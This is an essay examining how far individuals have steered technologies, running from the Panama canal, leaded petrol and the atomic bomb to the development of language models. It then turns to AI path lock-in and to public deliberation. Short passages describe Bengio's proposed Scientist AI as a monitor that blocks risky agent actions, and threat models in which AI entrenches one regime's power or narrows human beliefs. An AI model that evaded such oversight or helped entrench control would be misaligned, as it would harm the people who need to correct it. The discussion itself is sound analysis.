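In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the French diplomat Ferdinand de Lesseps to show what can happen when one persuasive person's vision prevails. De Lesseps, who was not an engineer, obtained permission from Egypt's ruler in 1854 to dig a canal at Suez, over British objections. He raised much of the money from small French investors. Egyptian peasants did the early digging as forced labour. When Egypt withdrew most of them, the contractors turned to newly designed steam dredgers. The canal, which ran at sea level without locks, opened in 1869.

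De Lesseps also wanted a sea-level canal at Panama, where the route crossed mountains and a river that flooded violently. In May 1879 he gathered 136 delegates in Paris to choose a plan. Adolphe Godin de Lépinay, one of the few engineers present who had worked in Central America, proposed damming the rivers to make a high lake and lifting ships to it through locks. De Lesseps pressed for his own plan, and 74 delegates, only 19 of them engineers, voted for it. Eight voted against, and the rest were absent or abstained.

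The delegates to the 1879 Paris congress could have stopped Ferdinand de Lesseps from pursuing a sea-level canal at Panama, but he had convened them. Investors nearly stopped him when his first share offer failed that summer. He sold the next one in 1880 only after visiting Panama and running a long publicity campaign. He accepted locks in 1887, eight years after the congress voted for his plan, when the company had spent most of its money. The company collapsed in 1889, after some 20,000 workers had died, mostly of disease. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that his success at Suez had given him the standing to persuade people and the confidence to ignore evidence, while those who suffered most had no say.

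That argument is convincing about the 1880s, when probably nobody but de Lesseps could have raised so much from the French public for such a plan. But in 1906, even after his failure, an international board of engineers advising the American government also favoured a sea-level canal, by 8 votes to 5. President Theodore Roosevelt and Congress overruled the majority, the Senate by only five votes, and the United States opened a canal with locks in 1914. The sea-level design had attracted experts with no loyalty to de Lesseps, so a different promoter might have made the same mistake later.

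### Midgley and his employers

The historian J. R. McNeill wrote that Thomas Midgley had more impact on the atmosphere than any other organism in Earth's history. Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, tested many chemicals before finding in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages the engine. In 1928, he and two colleagues developed the first of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for use in refrigerators.

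Midgley found that a lead compound prevented engine knocking, but General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey decided to sell it, through a joint company. General Motors knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but anyone could make alcohol, while a patented additive could earn a large profit on every gallon. Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself had needed weeks off work to recover from it. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant. Midgley washed his hands in the compound in front of reporters to persuade them that it was safe.

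Public officials then had a real chance to intervene. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, its makers suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. The physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned that poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. An expert committee studied the question for about seven months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it asked for more publicly funded studies. Congress did not pay for them, and for decades industry funded most of the research.

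American regulators began to limit lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after the first sale.

CFCs took less time to phase out, although their harm was much harder to foresee. They replaced toxic or flammable refrigerants, and nobody in 1930 had reason to suspect they would affect the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the danger in 1974. Governments signed a treaty in 1987, and nearly all production ended by 2010. Users could switch more easily because a few large companies made most of the supply and could sell substitutes.

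Someone else could have introduced leaded petrol and CFCs if Midgley had not. Chemists had known both tetraethyl lead and his first CFC since the nineteenth century, and others were also looking for fuel additives. A remedy for knocking was very likely, but lead was not the only one, and a German company was selling an additive made from iron by 1926. The companies' preference for a patentable product probably mattered more than who their engineer was. McNeill credits Midgley alone with choices that boards, regulators and hundreds of millions of drivers also made.

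### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish their further findings. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway in the spring of 1939, reporting that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. After that, physicists in several countries could see that a bomb might be possible.

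Szilard then drafted the 1939 letter of warning to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. Its immediate result was a committee that at first spent only $6,000. The American effort became serious two years later, after physicists in Britain worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than assumed. Without Szilard, someone else would probably have alerted Washington. Individual refusals made little difference either. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in late 1944 because Germany no longer seemed to be building a weapon, but the work continued.

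General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, had more influence over when the bomb arrived. Within days he had secured a large stock of uranium ore, a site in Tennessee and the highest priority for materials. He backed several ways of producing bomb material at once, so that one failure would not stop the project. The first bomb was ready in July 1945. Under a slower manager, it might have been ready six months later, after the war with Japan had ended. The United States would still have built nuclear weapons, but it might not have destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

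In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report. They argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed for international control of the weapon and would start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists advising the government replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory in July, only 15 percent wanted to leave the method of use to the military. Szilard sent a petition through official channels, but it never reached the President.

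Harry Truman could have stopped the atomic bombing of Japan. He had learned the details of the project only in April, after Roosevelt died, and Groves later described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference" with existing plans. A new president who halted a two-billion-dollar weapon would have had to explain that choice to the families of everyone killed afterwards. Individual decisions within the plan still had enormous consequences. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took Kyoto off the target list against Groves's wishes. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade the use of a third bomb without his express authority.

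The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, helped by spies in the American project. Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has built its own and then given them up.

### One person who went ahead and one who refused

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to give them a rare mutation that protects against HIV. Neither girl had exactly that mutation, and the changes he made had never been tested in people. Doctors had safer ways to prevent infection in these families.

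This case closely fits the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the tools, and the organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that going ahead would be irresponsible without proof of safety and broad public agreement, but their statement was not binding. Several American scientists knew something of He's plans, and some objected to him in private, but none spoke out publicly. A Chinese court later found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

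If He Jiankui had not edited human embryos, somebody else would probably have tried before long. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but his government did not allow it. He Jiankui therefore mainly affected the timing of the technique, and perhaps its reputation. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. The setback to the field was not permanent, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing. The girls born from He Jiankui's experiment cannot have their original genes restored, and they may pass the changes on to their children.

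Frances Kelsey had the power to block a new drug. She joined the US Food and Drug Administration in August 1960, and one of her first tasks was to review an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and objected each time the company came back. She later read a report of nerve damage in British patients and asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times.

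In November 1961 German doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Some 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, but officials counted only 17 in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given out samples for trials. Britain had about 2,000 cases in roughly three and a half years of sales. At the same rate per person, a year of American sales would have caused about 2,000 more. This crude estimate suggests how much depended on Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug at the Food and Drug Administration.

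Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first objected, so luck played a part. She also had support. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application with her found it inadequate too, and a public law gave her objection its force. Delay did patients little harm, because other sedatives were available, and the agency could still approve the drug later. It did so in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

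### OpenAI and language models

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI distinguished itself by continuing to enlarge a simple version of it. Alec Radford led the work on the first GPT model in 2018, and Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others pushed for larger ones. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, fell along a smooth curve as the model grew. With enough data and computing power, making a model ten times larger cut its loss by about 16 percent. This gave the company reason to expect that a much larger model would be worth the money.

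The table shows how close others were, measured by parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
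| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |

Rivals matched GPT-3's size in about a year, but not all of them did so independently. Huawei and Naver had seen that the method worked before they announced their own versions, just as Hancock had seen a sample of Goodyear's rubber. The earlier rows are better evidence of independent work, since other companies were already building increasingly large models before GPT-3, though none had built one ten times the size of Turing-NLG. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have reached that scale within a year or two. No single person at OpenAI was decisive, since the project needed Radford's experiments, other researchers' forecasts and the billion dollars that Sam Altman had obtained from Microsoft in 2019.

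The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was a small technical step. Developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI trained one to hold a conversation, made it available on a free web page and called it a research preview. By one estimate, it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Sam Altman and his colleagues chose to release it with little outside control. Helen Toner, then a board member, later said that the board learned of the release on Twitter.

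Several other companies could have brought chatbots to a mass audience before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research. Google showed its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 but let only a limited number of people try it. Two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbots left and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. In November, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew its public demonstration after three days of criticism.

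By the end of March 2023, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Baidu had all released chatbots. ChatGPT had hurried them, so their release dates don't show how long they would otherwise have waited. Character.AI's launch makes it hard to believe that OpenAI brought public chatbots forward by several years. Without ChatGPT, a popular general assistant might have come some months later, or perhaps a year or more later if other companies had been as cautious as Google. OpenAI could have taken ChatGPT offline at any time, but after that spring most users would have gone to a competitor.

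### Why famous cases mislead

Historians remember the individuals who shaped major technologies because the results were extreme. Suppose 1,000 people each get a chance to influence a technology, and the sizes of their effects follow a bell curve. The ten largest effects would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A reader who knew only about those ten people would greatly overestimate what a typical person in such a position can do.

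Many people who delayed or withheld a technology are also missing from the record. Kelsey became famous because other countries sold thalidomide and their doctors could see the damage. An official who delays a good medicine for a year may cause deaths on a similar scale and remain unknown. Nobody will know about someone who makes a dangerous discovery and never mentions it, unless somebody else publishes the discovery.

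It would be fairer to study people who were removed by chance, regardless of their achievements. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), which follows the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Prominent scientists had evidently influenced which ideas their fields pursued, partly by discouraging newcomers. But these were narrow areas of medical research, and nobody has a comparable sample for canals, weapons or AI models.

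## Whether AI is already committed to one path

People can steer a technology most easily while several designs are still competing, and for AI that period may be over. Developers now build nearly all the most capable systems the same way. They take a large neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of a text. They then give it tasks and adjust the numbers so that successful attempts become more likely. AI is locked in if research, chips, money and skills are now so concentrated on this method that developers could hardly switch to another.

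AI companies are more committed to neural networks than to the transformer, the design used in most large models. A company could replace the transformer and keep its data, its chips and most of its staff, but giving up neural networks altogether would make much of that worthless. Building ever larger data centres is a separate commitment, which a company could drop while still using neural networks.

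### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software, not because it is better. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out to other approaches for decades before they succeeded. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary mathematics but lacked suitable machines. An ordinary processor works through its instructions largely in sequence, while a neural network needs vast numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Engineers built special machines for neural networks, but without a consumer market, none lasted.

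Video games created the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for drawing images. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs were also good at training neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker feared that the next generation of chips would also be designed for the methods that were already popular. At the time, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore designed for those methods. She says this caused trouble for capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips.

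Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have worked well on better hardware. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that GPUs favoured the transformer, but that this does not prove its rivals superior. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the hardware lottery also speeds up progress, because researchers concentrate on what they can already run. Its example of a method the lottery might hold back is text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it, instead of writing from left to right.

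Researchers have some influence over which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build those machines. GPUs are also fairly flexible. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), they remain the usual choice for training the largest models, while the more specialised chips from Google and Amazon are a credible alternative but harder to adapt to other work. If those chips replaced GPUs, switching to a different technological path would become more expensive.

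### Has AI research narrowed?

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), the best-known early attempt to measure this, sorted papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. One of its measures adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means less diversity. If four topics each had a quarter of the papers, the total would be 0.25. If one had 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it would be 0.52. They found that diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped growing around 2017, although the number of papers was still rising rapidly.

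They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was narrower than the rest. Companies concentrated on language, vision and computing infrastructure, and did less work on health or on AI's social effects. But some of the narrowest institutions were leading American universities, including Stanford and MIT, so company ownership can't fully explain the narrowness. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with money from the largest technology companies are cited more and are also more insular, which may help a narrow agenda spread.

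Most later studies report a similar trend, though they date it differently. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021. They found that attention spread more evenly across topics until about 2012 and then became more concentrated, at the same time as Klinger and his co-authors saw diversity rising. The two studies used different papers and measures, but neither found research broadening by the end of the 2010s.

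The newest evidence covers all of computer science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of random pairs of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, while papers in mathematics and physics did not. The trend started well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, so chatbots did not cause it. Some of the trend probably comes from computer scientists in other areas taking up AI, which would make computer science narrower without narrowing AI research itself.

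The field is concentrated but still changing. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year were about language models, under 4 percent of that year's total. In 2025 there were 3,720, or about 19 percent. Researchers can evidently change subject within three years when they see a reason to, although in this case they moved further along the path they were already on.

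### Money and skills

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how such spending leads to more. Computing power allows a company to build better models, the models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more equipment. University groups can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest ones. Many of their students also leave, with 70 percent of new AI PhDs going straight into industry, according to a finding cited in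 *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). Skills also build on earlier skills. Zhou and his co-authors found that countries were more likely to become strong in an AI topic if they were already strong in related ones.

The $3 trillion seems to commit the companies to needing a great deal of computing more than to any one design. A building with a good power supply can house almost any kind of computer, and GPUs can run any method that consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The companies would probably adopt a method that did the same work with a hundredth of the computing, but they have mixed reasons to look for one, because it would also let competitors without data centres catch up.

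An older critique concerned the goal of AI research, not its methods. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues argued that the field had fixed on autonomous systems that outperform people, and that this would concentrate power in an engineering elite. They wanted funders to support tools that help people cooperate, in the tradition that produced personal computers and the internet. Their examples were Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project. They also called the dominant vision unproductive, which is much less convincing now. Their worry about concentration has held up better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

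### Rival paths and their backers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that systems trained mainly on text will never understand the physical world well enough. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. AMI Labs is building world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change so that a system can compare possible actions before taking one. LeCun's version predicts a simplified description of what comes next. It might predict that a cup pushed off a table will break, without predicting where each piece will land.

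Khanbayov and Kurban use a set of warning signs to identify five topics likely to surge by 2028, including world models. In an earlier test, only 27 percent of the topics identified this way went on to surge, though that was twice the rate for topics in general. World models would also be a fairly small departure from current AI, since they are still neural networks and run on the chips that Nvidia already sells.

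Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to change what AI systems are for. His non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would suggest explanations for what people observe and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could also use it to supervise other systems. When an AI agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

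One difficulty with Bengio's design is that customers pay for systems that get work done. Another is that someone could easily turn a very good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. The design could still be safer than today's agents, but only if people used it as intended.

Others are trying to change the hardware. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes chips that use the physical behaviour of their circuits to compute, with algorithms designed to match. Unconventional AI, a start-up with a similar aim, raised $475 million in December 2025, and the British government's research agency ARIA has a £42 million programme to find much cheaper AI hardware. Inception, a start-up working on text diffusion, raised $50 million in 2025.

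These sums are tiny compared with spending on the main path. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). At that rate, it takes them about 12 hours to spend what AMI Labs raised and about 20 minutes to spend what LawZero started with. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance in research, since much of the $740 billion pays for serving customers, and the large companies also study alternatives in their own laboratories. Even so, no rival to the main path has had nearly enough money to show how good it could become.

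### The case that the path was earned

In 2020 Hooker doubted that ever larger networks were worth their cost. She noted that nearly doubling the size of one image model had raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and she compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. Those doubts look much weaker now. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*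 (2026).

On this view, investors and researchers concentrated on large neural networks because those networks worked. If investors had funded every approach equally, they might still be waiting for such results.

The method has also changed a great deal since 2022. The first version of ChatGPT answered immediately, after training that relied heavily on people's ratings of its answers. Since 2024 developers have trained models by trial and reward on problems whose answers a computer can check, and have let them reason at length before answering. They have also added images, software tools and teams of agents. Different approaches to AI are easier to combine than different railway gauges. The Riemann proof combined two that researchers once treated as rivals, since Lean comes from an older tradition of formal logic.

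But developers made almost all these changes by adding something to a large pretrained network, so the changes are good evidence that the path has room for new ideas and weaker evidence that anyone could leave it.

### Why success does not settle the matter

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a procedure that always takes the steepest way downhill. It stops at the bottom of the nearest valley, though a deeper one, representing better science, may lie beyond the next ridge. Researchers rarely leave established approaches because reviewers learned the old methods, students spend years mastering them, and grant agencies want early results that a new approach cannot yet supply. Mabrok concludes that today's science is almost certainly not the best that the same effort could have produced. This is hard to test because the alternative theories were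 never developed.

The comparison fits AI only in part, because small steps in AI are still bringing large gains, whereas at the bottom of a valley they no longer help. These gains make it reasonable to continue, but they also mean few people feel any need to look for another path.

It would be hard to find out whether they should if AI resembled Arthur's case of a design that starts worse but improves faster. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending on a method cuts the leading method's error by 16 percent and a neglected method's error by 25 percent, but the neglected method starts with 50 percent more error. After a hundredfold increase in spending on both, the neglected method would still have about 20 percent more error, and most funders would drop it. It would overtake the leader only after spending on both had increased nearly 4,000-fold. Most methods that look worse are worse, and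 nobody would know in advance whether to keep paying for this one that long.

People also have to agree on what counts as success. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that companies' definitions of artificial general intelligence affect what everyone measures. OpenAI's definition refers to economically valuable work, so a system that helped citizens settle a dispute might hardly count. Researchers also disagree about what failures mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a camp that takes systematic failures as a sign that human-like thinking needs a different kind of design. Others think further work on existing systems will fix these failures.

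Mathematics is a particularly poor guide to safety. A computer can check a Lean proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it, but there is no comparable way to check whether an agent with access to a company's computers will behave well next month. A less capable design could be the better choice if people could correct its mistakes more easily, which is the quality Collingridge valued. So the Riemann proof does not rebut Bengio's argument, though it does make his advice harder to accept, because people now know more about what they might be giving up.

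### Lock-in of values and power

Staying with transformers for another 20 years might be a serious mistake, but people could still correct it. Some authors fear a lock-in that nobody could undo, in which advanced AI, built by any method, could keep one government, company or set of values in control for centuries or much longer.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI might preserve the aims of a regime's founder. Past regimes ended partly because rulers died, successors changed course and officials disobeyed. If each new ruler had a 90 percent chance of keeping the founder's aims, the aims would survive 20 successions only 12 percent of the time. AI systems could carry out the founder's instructions without dying, and could store those instructions as digital copies. If each of nine copies had a 1 in 1,000 chance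 of an error at a given point between checks, the majority would be wrong at that point only about once in 8 trillion checks.

Foreign enemies and rebels could still threaten such an institution. The three authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), comparing the present to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that events within the lifetimes of people now alive could have lasting effects of this kind.

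These arguments are about what is possible. Somebody would first have to gain enormous power, and developers would have to know how to make AI systems reliably follow a given set of aims, which they don't yet. Preserving a text is also easier than preserving its meaning. Judges with a perfect copy of an eighteenth-century constitution still argue about what it requires in situations its authors never imagined. An AI system might be able to predict what the founders would have wanted, but only if it modelled them accurately.

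The choice of technical path could affect this danger. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) observes that as one general model takes over work in more areas of life, whoever controls it gains influence over all those areas. Many small, specialised systems with different owners would spread that influence more widely. But changing the method would not be enough, since a single company could also control the best world model.

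### Do chatbots make people think alike?

Ideas could also become fixed without anyone seizing power. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that AI models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn again from those they have influenced. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it.

In their model, one AI and N − 1 users each try to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁ compared with its own, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. When confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

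(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the figure is above 1, confidence reinforces itself and the group settles on a false answer; otherwise, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, weights of 0.12 give 1.44, which is enough for lock-in, while weights of 0.08 give 0.64. Having millions of users would not necessarily push the figure above 1, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything else that could interrupt this feedback.

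They then ran simulations in which a small language model played 100 people debating topics from a Reddit forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority that had read everyone's opinions, and after 200 rounds most opinions had clustered near one extreme. This shows that the loop can occur among language models, which may defer more readily than people do.

Qiu and his co-authors analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the ideas in the users' messages and focused on the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. By their main measure, the diversity of these ideas fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most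 active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after such changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

The paper describes this as "partially supporting" its hypothesis, which seems fair. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and only an experiment that randomly assigned people to different chatbots could rule that out. A drop in diversity also falls well short of lock-in. People may use a new version for different tasks, and a group can become less diverse by agreeing on something true.

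They also suggested that science might drift towards whatever language models favour. Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of this by 2025. Papers in medicine and the life sciences seemed to lose diversity quickly after 2022, but much of the drop came from standard passages about licences and authors' contributions, which made the papers look more alike than they were. But published papers may be slow to show such an effect, since many report work that began years earlier.

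### Signs that AI can still change course

AI would look less committed to one path if a frontier developer replaced the core of its main product with a method from outside, such as text diffusion or a world model, within a few years of seeing it work. Adding another tool to a pretrained network would be much weaker evidence. It would also be encouraging if manufacturers built chips for a method that was not yet profitable, or if companies' own research began to cover a wider range of topics.

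Trials that gave competing AI methods equal budgets would be more informative about lock-in than counts of papers. If a rival did as well as the leading method and then attracted chips, staff and customers, the field would not be locked in. If it did better and still could not attract them, that would be strong evidence of lock-in.

If AI can still change path on safety, the hardest test is whether a leading developer would adopt a less capable design because people could control it better, and keep it even if competitors did not adopt it. For the path to remain open on values and power, people would need to be able to remove those who control the most capable systems, change the rules those systems follow, and switch suppliers without losing much.

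## How well public decision processes have worked

If AI developers can still change course, somebody has to decide whether they should. Governments have involved ordinary citizens in such decisions since at least the 1970s, and AI companies began to do so in 2023. The older cases are more useful for judging results because we know what happened afterwards.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA. The pause that American biologists had agreed on in 1974 was over, and new federal guidelines allowed the work under strict containment. Some Harvard scientists still thought it too dangerous for a crowded city and took their objections to the mayor. In July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt. The city also set up a citizens'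 review.

The city manager picked the review board. Its members included a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and the owner of a heating-oil business, who chaired it. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. Over about four months they spent more than a hundred hours hearing scientists on both sides and discussing the evidence. In January 1977 they unanimously advised the city to allow the research, with somewhat stricter precautions than the federal rules required. The council wrote these recommendations into law in February.

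The decision has held up well. Biologists soon found the danger smaller than they had feared, and the federal government relaxed its rules within a few years. The extra precautions may have been unnecessary, but they didn't drive the research away, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The process delayed the research by about seven months.

The board's question was manageable because it concerned one kind of experiment in one city. Harvard also held off on the experiments while the board worked, so the university had good reason to help the members reach a decision.

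### A finished reactor in Austria

By 1978 Austria had built its first nuclear power station, a light-water reactor at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to start it, but opposition had grown during construction, and parliament put the law permitting it to a binding referendum. On 5 November, 50.5 percent voted no. A switch by fewer than 15,000 of the 3.2 million voters would have allowed the reactor to start. In December parliament banned nuclear power. Utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby.

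The vote reflected more than opinions about reactors, because Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought about nuclear power. Kreisky lost but stayed on, and won a larger majority six months later.

Voters had complete control over the reactor, but only after the country had paid for it. Rejecting the plant in a 1971 vote, before construction began, would have cost almost nothing. But few Austrians were worried about nuclear power then, and voters would probably have approved the plant. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to voters as well as officials, because rejecting a technology early costs little, but voters know little about it at that stage.

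### Danish consensus conferences

Denmark tried to involve the public earlier. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, held consensus conferences on subjects such as gene technology, food irradiation and the human genome. For each conference, the board chose a panel of about 14 lay volunteers of varied age, sex, education and occupation. The panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing its own questions. It then questioned experts in public for several days, wrote a report and presented it to politicians and the press.

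The board chose the topic, but the panel decided what to ask about it. This freedom matters because experts may not think to mention what worries other people. Parliament did not have to follow the panel's advice, though it sometimes did. After the first conference, it excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a research programme. After a 1989 panel opposed irradiating food in general, Parliament allowed the method only for dried spices.

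It is hard to know how much the panels changed these decisions, since some politicians probably agreed with them already. The arrangement also depended on political goodwill. In 2011 the government ended public funding for the board, which continued as a private foundation.

### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. An independent steering board ran it. Over about six weeks, people held more than 600 local meetings and returned some 37,000 questionnaires. Just over half of respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

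Anyone could take part, so people with strong opinions were more likely to. University of East Anglia researchers surveyed a representative sample of about 1,360 people that summer and found milder views, with 36 percent opposing GM food, 13 percent supporting it and 39 percent doing neither. The steering board had expected strong opinions to be overrepresented, so it recruited 77 other people to discuss the subject in small groups, study it for two weeks and meet again. They began less hostile than the volunteers but became more worried as they learned more, so self-selection doesn't explain all the opposition.

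The debate also closed too early, days before the government's scientific review appeared and before the results of large farm trials came out in October. In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize with conditions and rejected two other crops because of the harm to wildlife in the trials. The maker of the maize then gave up on it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted, but the farm trials and commercial considerations explain the outcome better than the debate does.

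### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, let members of the public write rules for an AI model. Anthropic already trained Claude by using principles from a written constitution to judge which of two possible answers was better. The researchers could therefore change who wrote the principles without changing the rest of the training.

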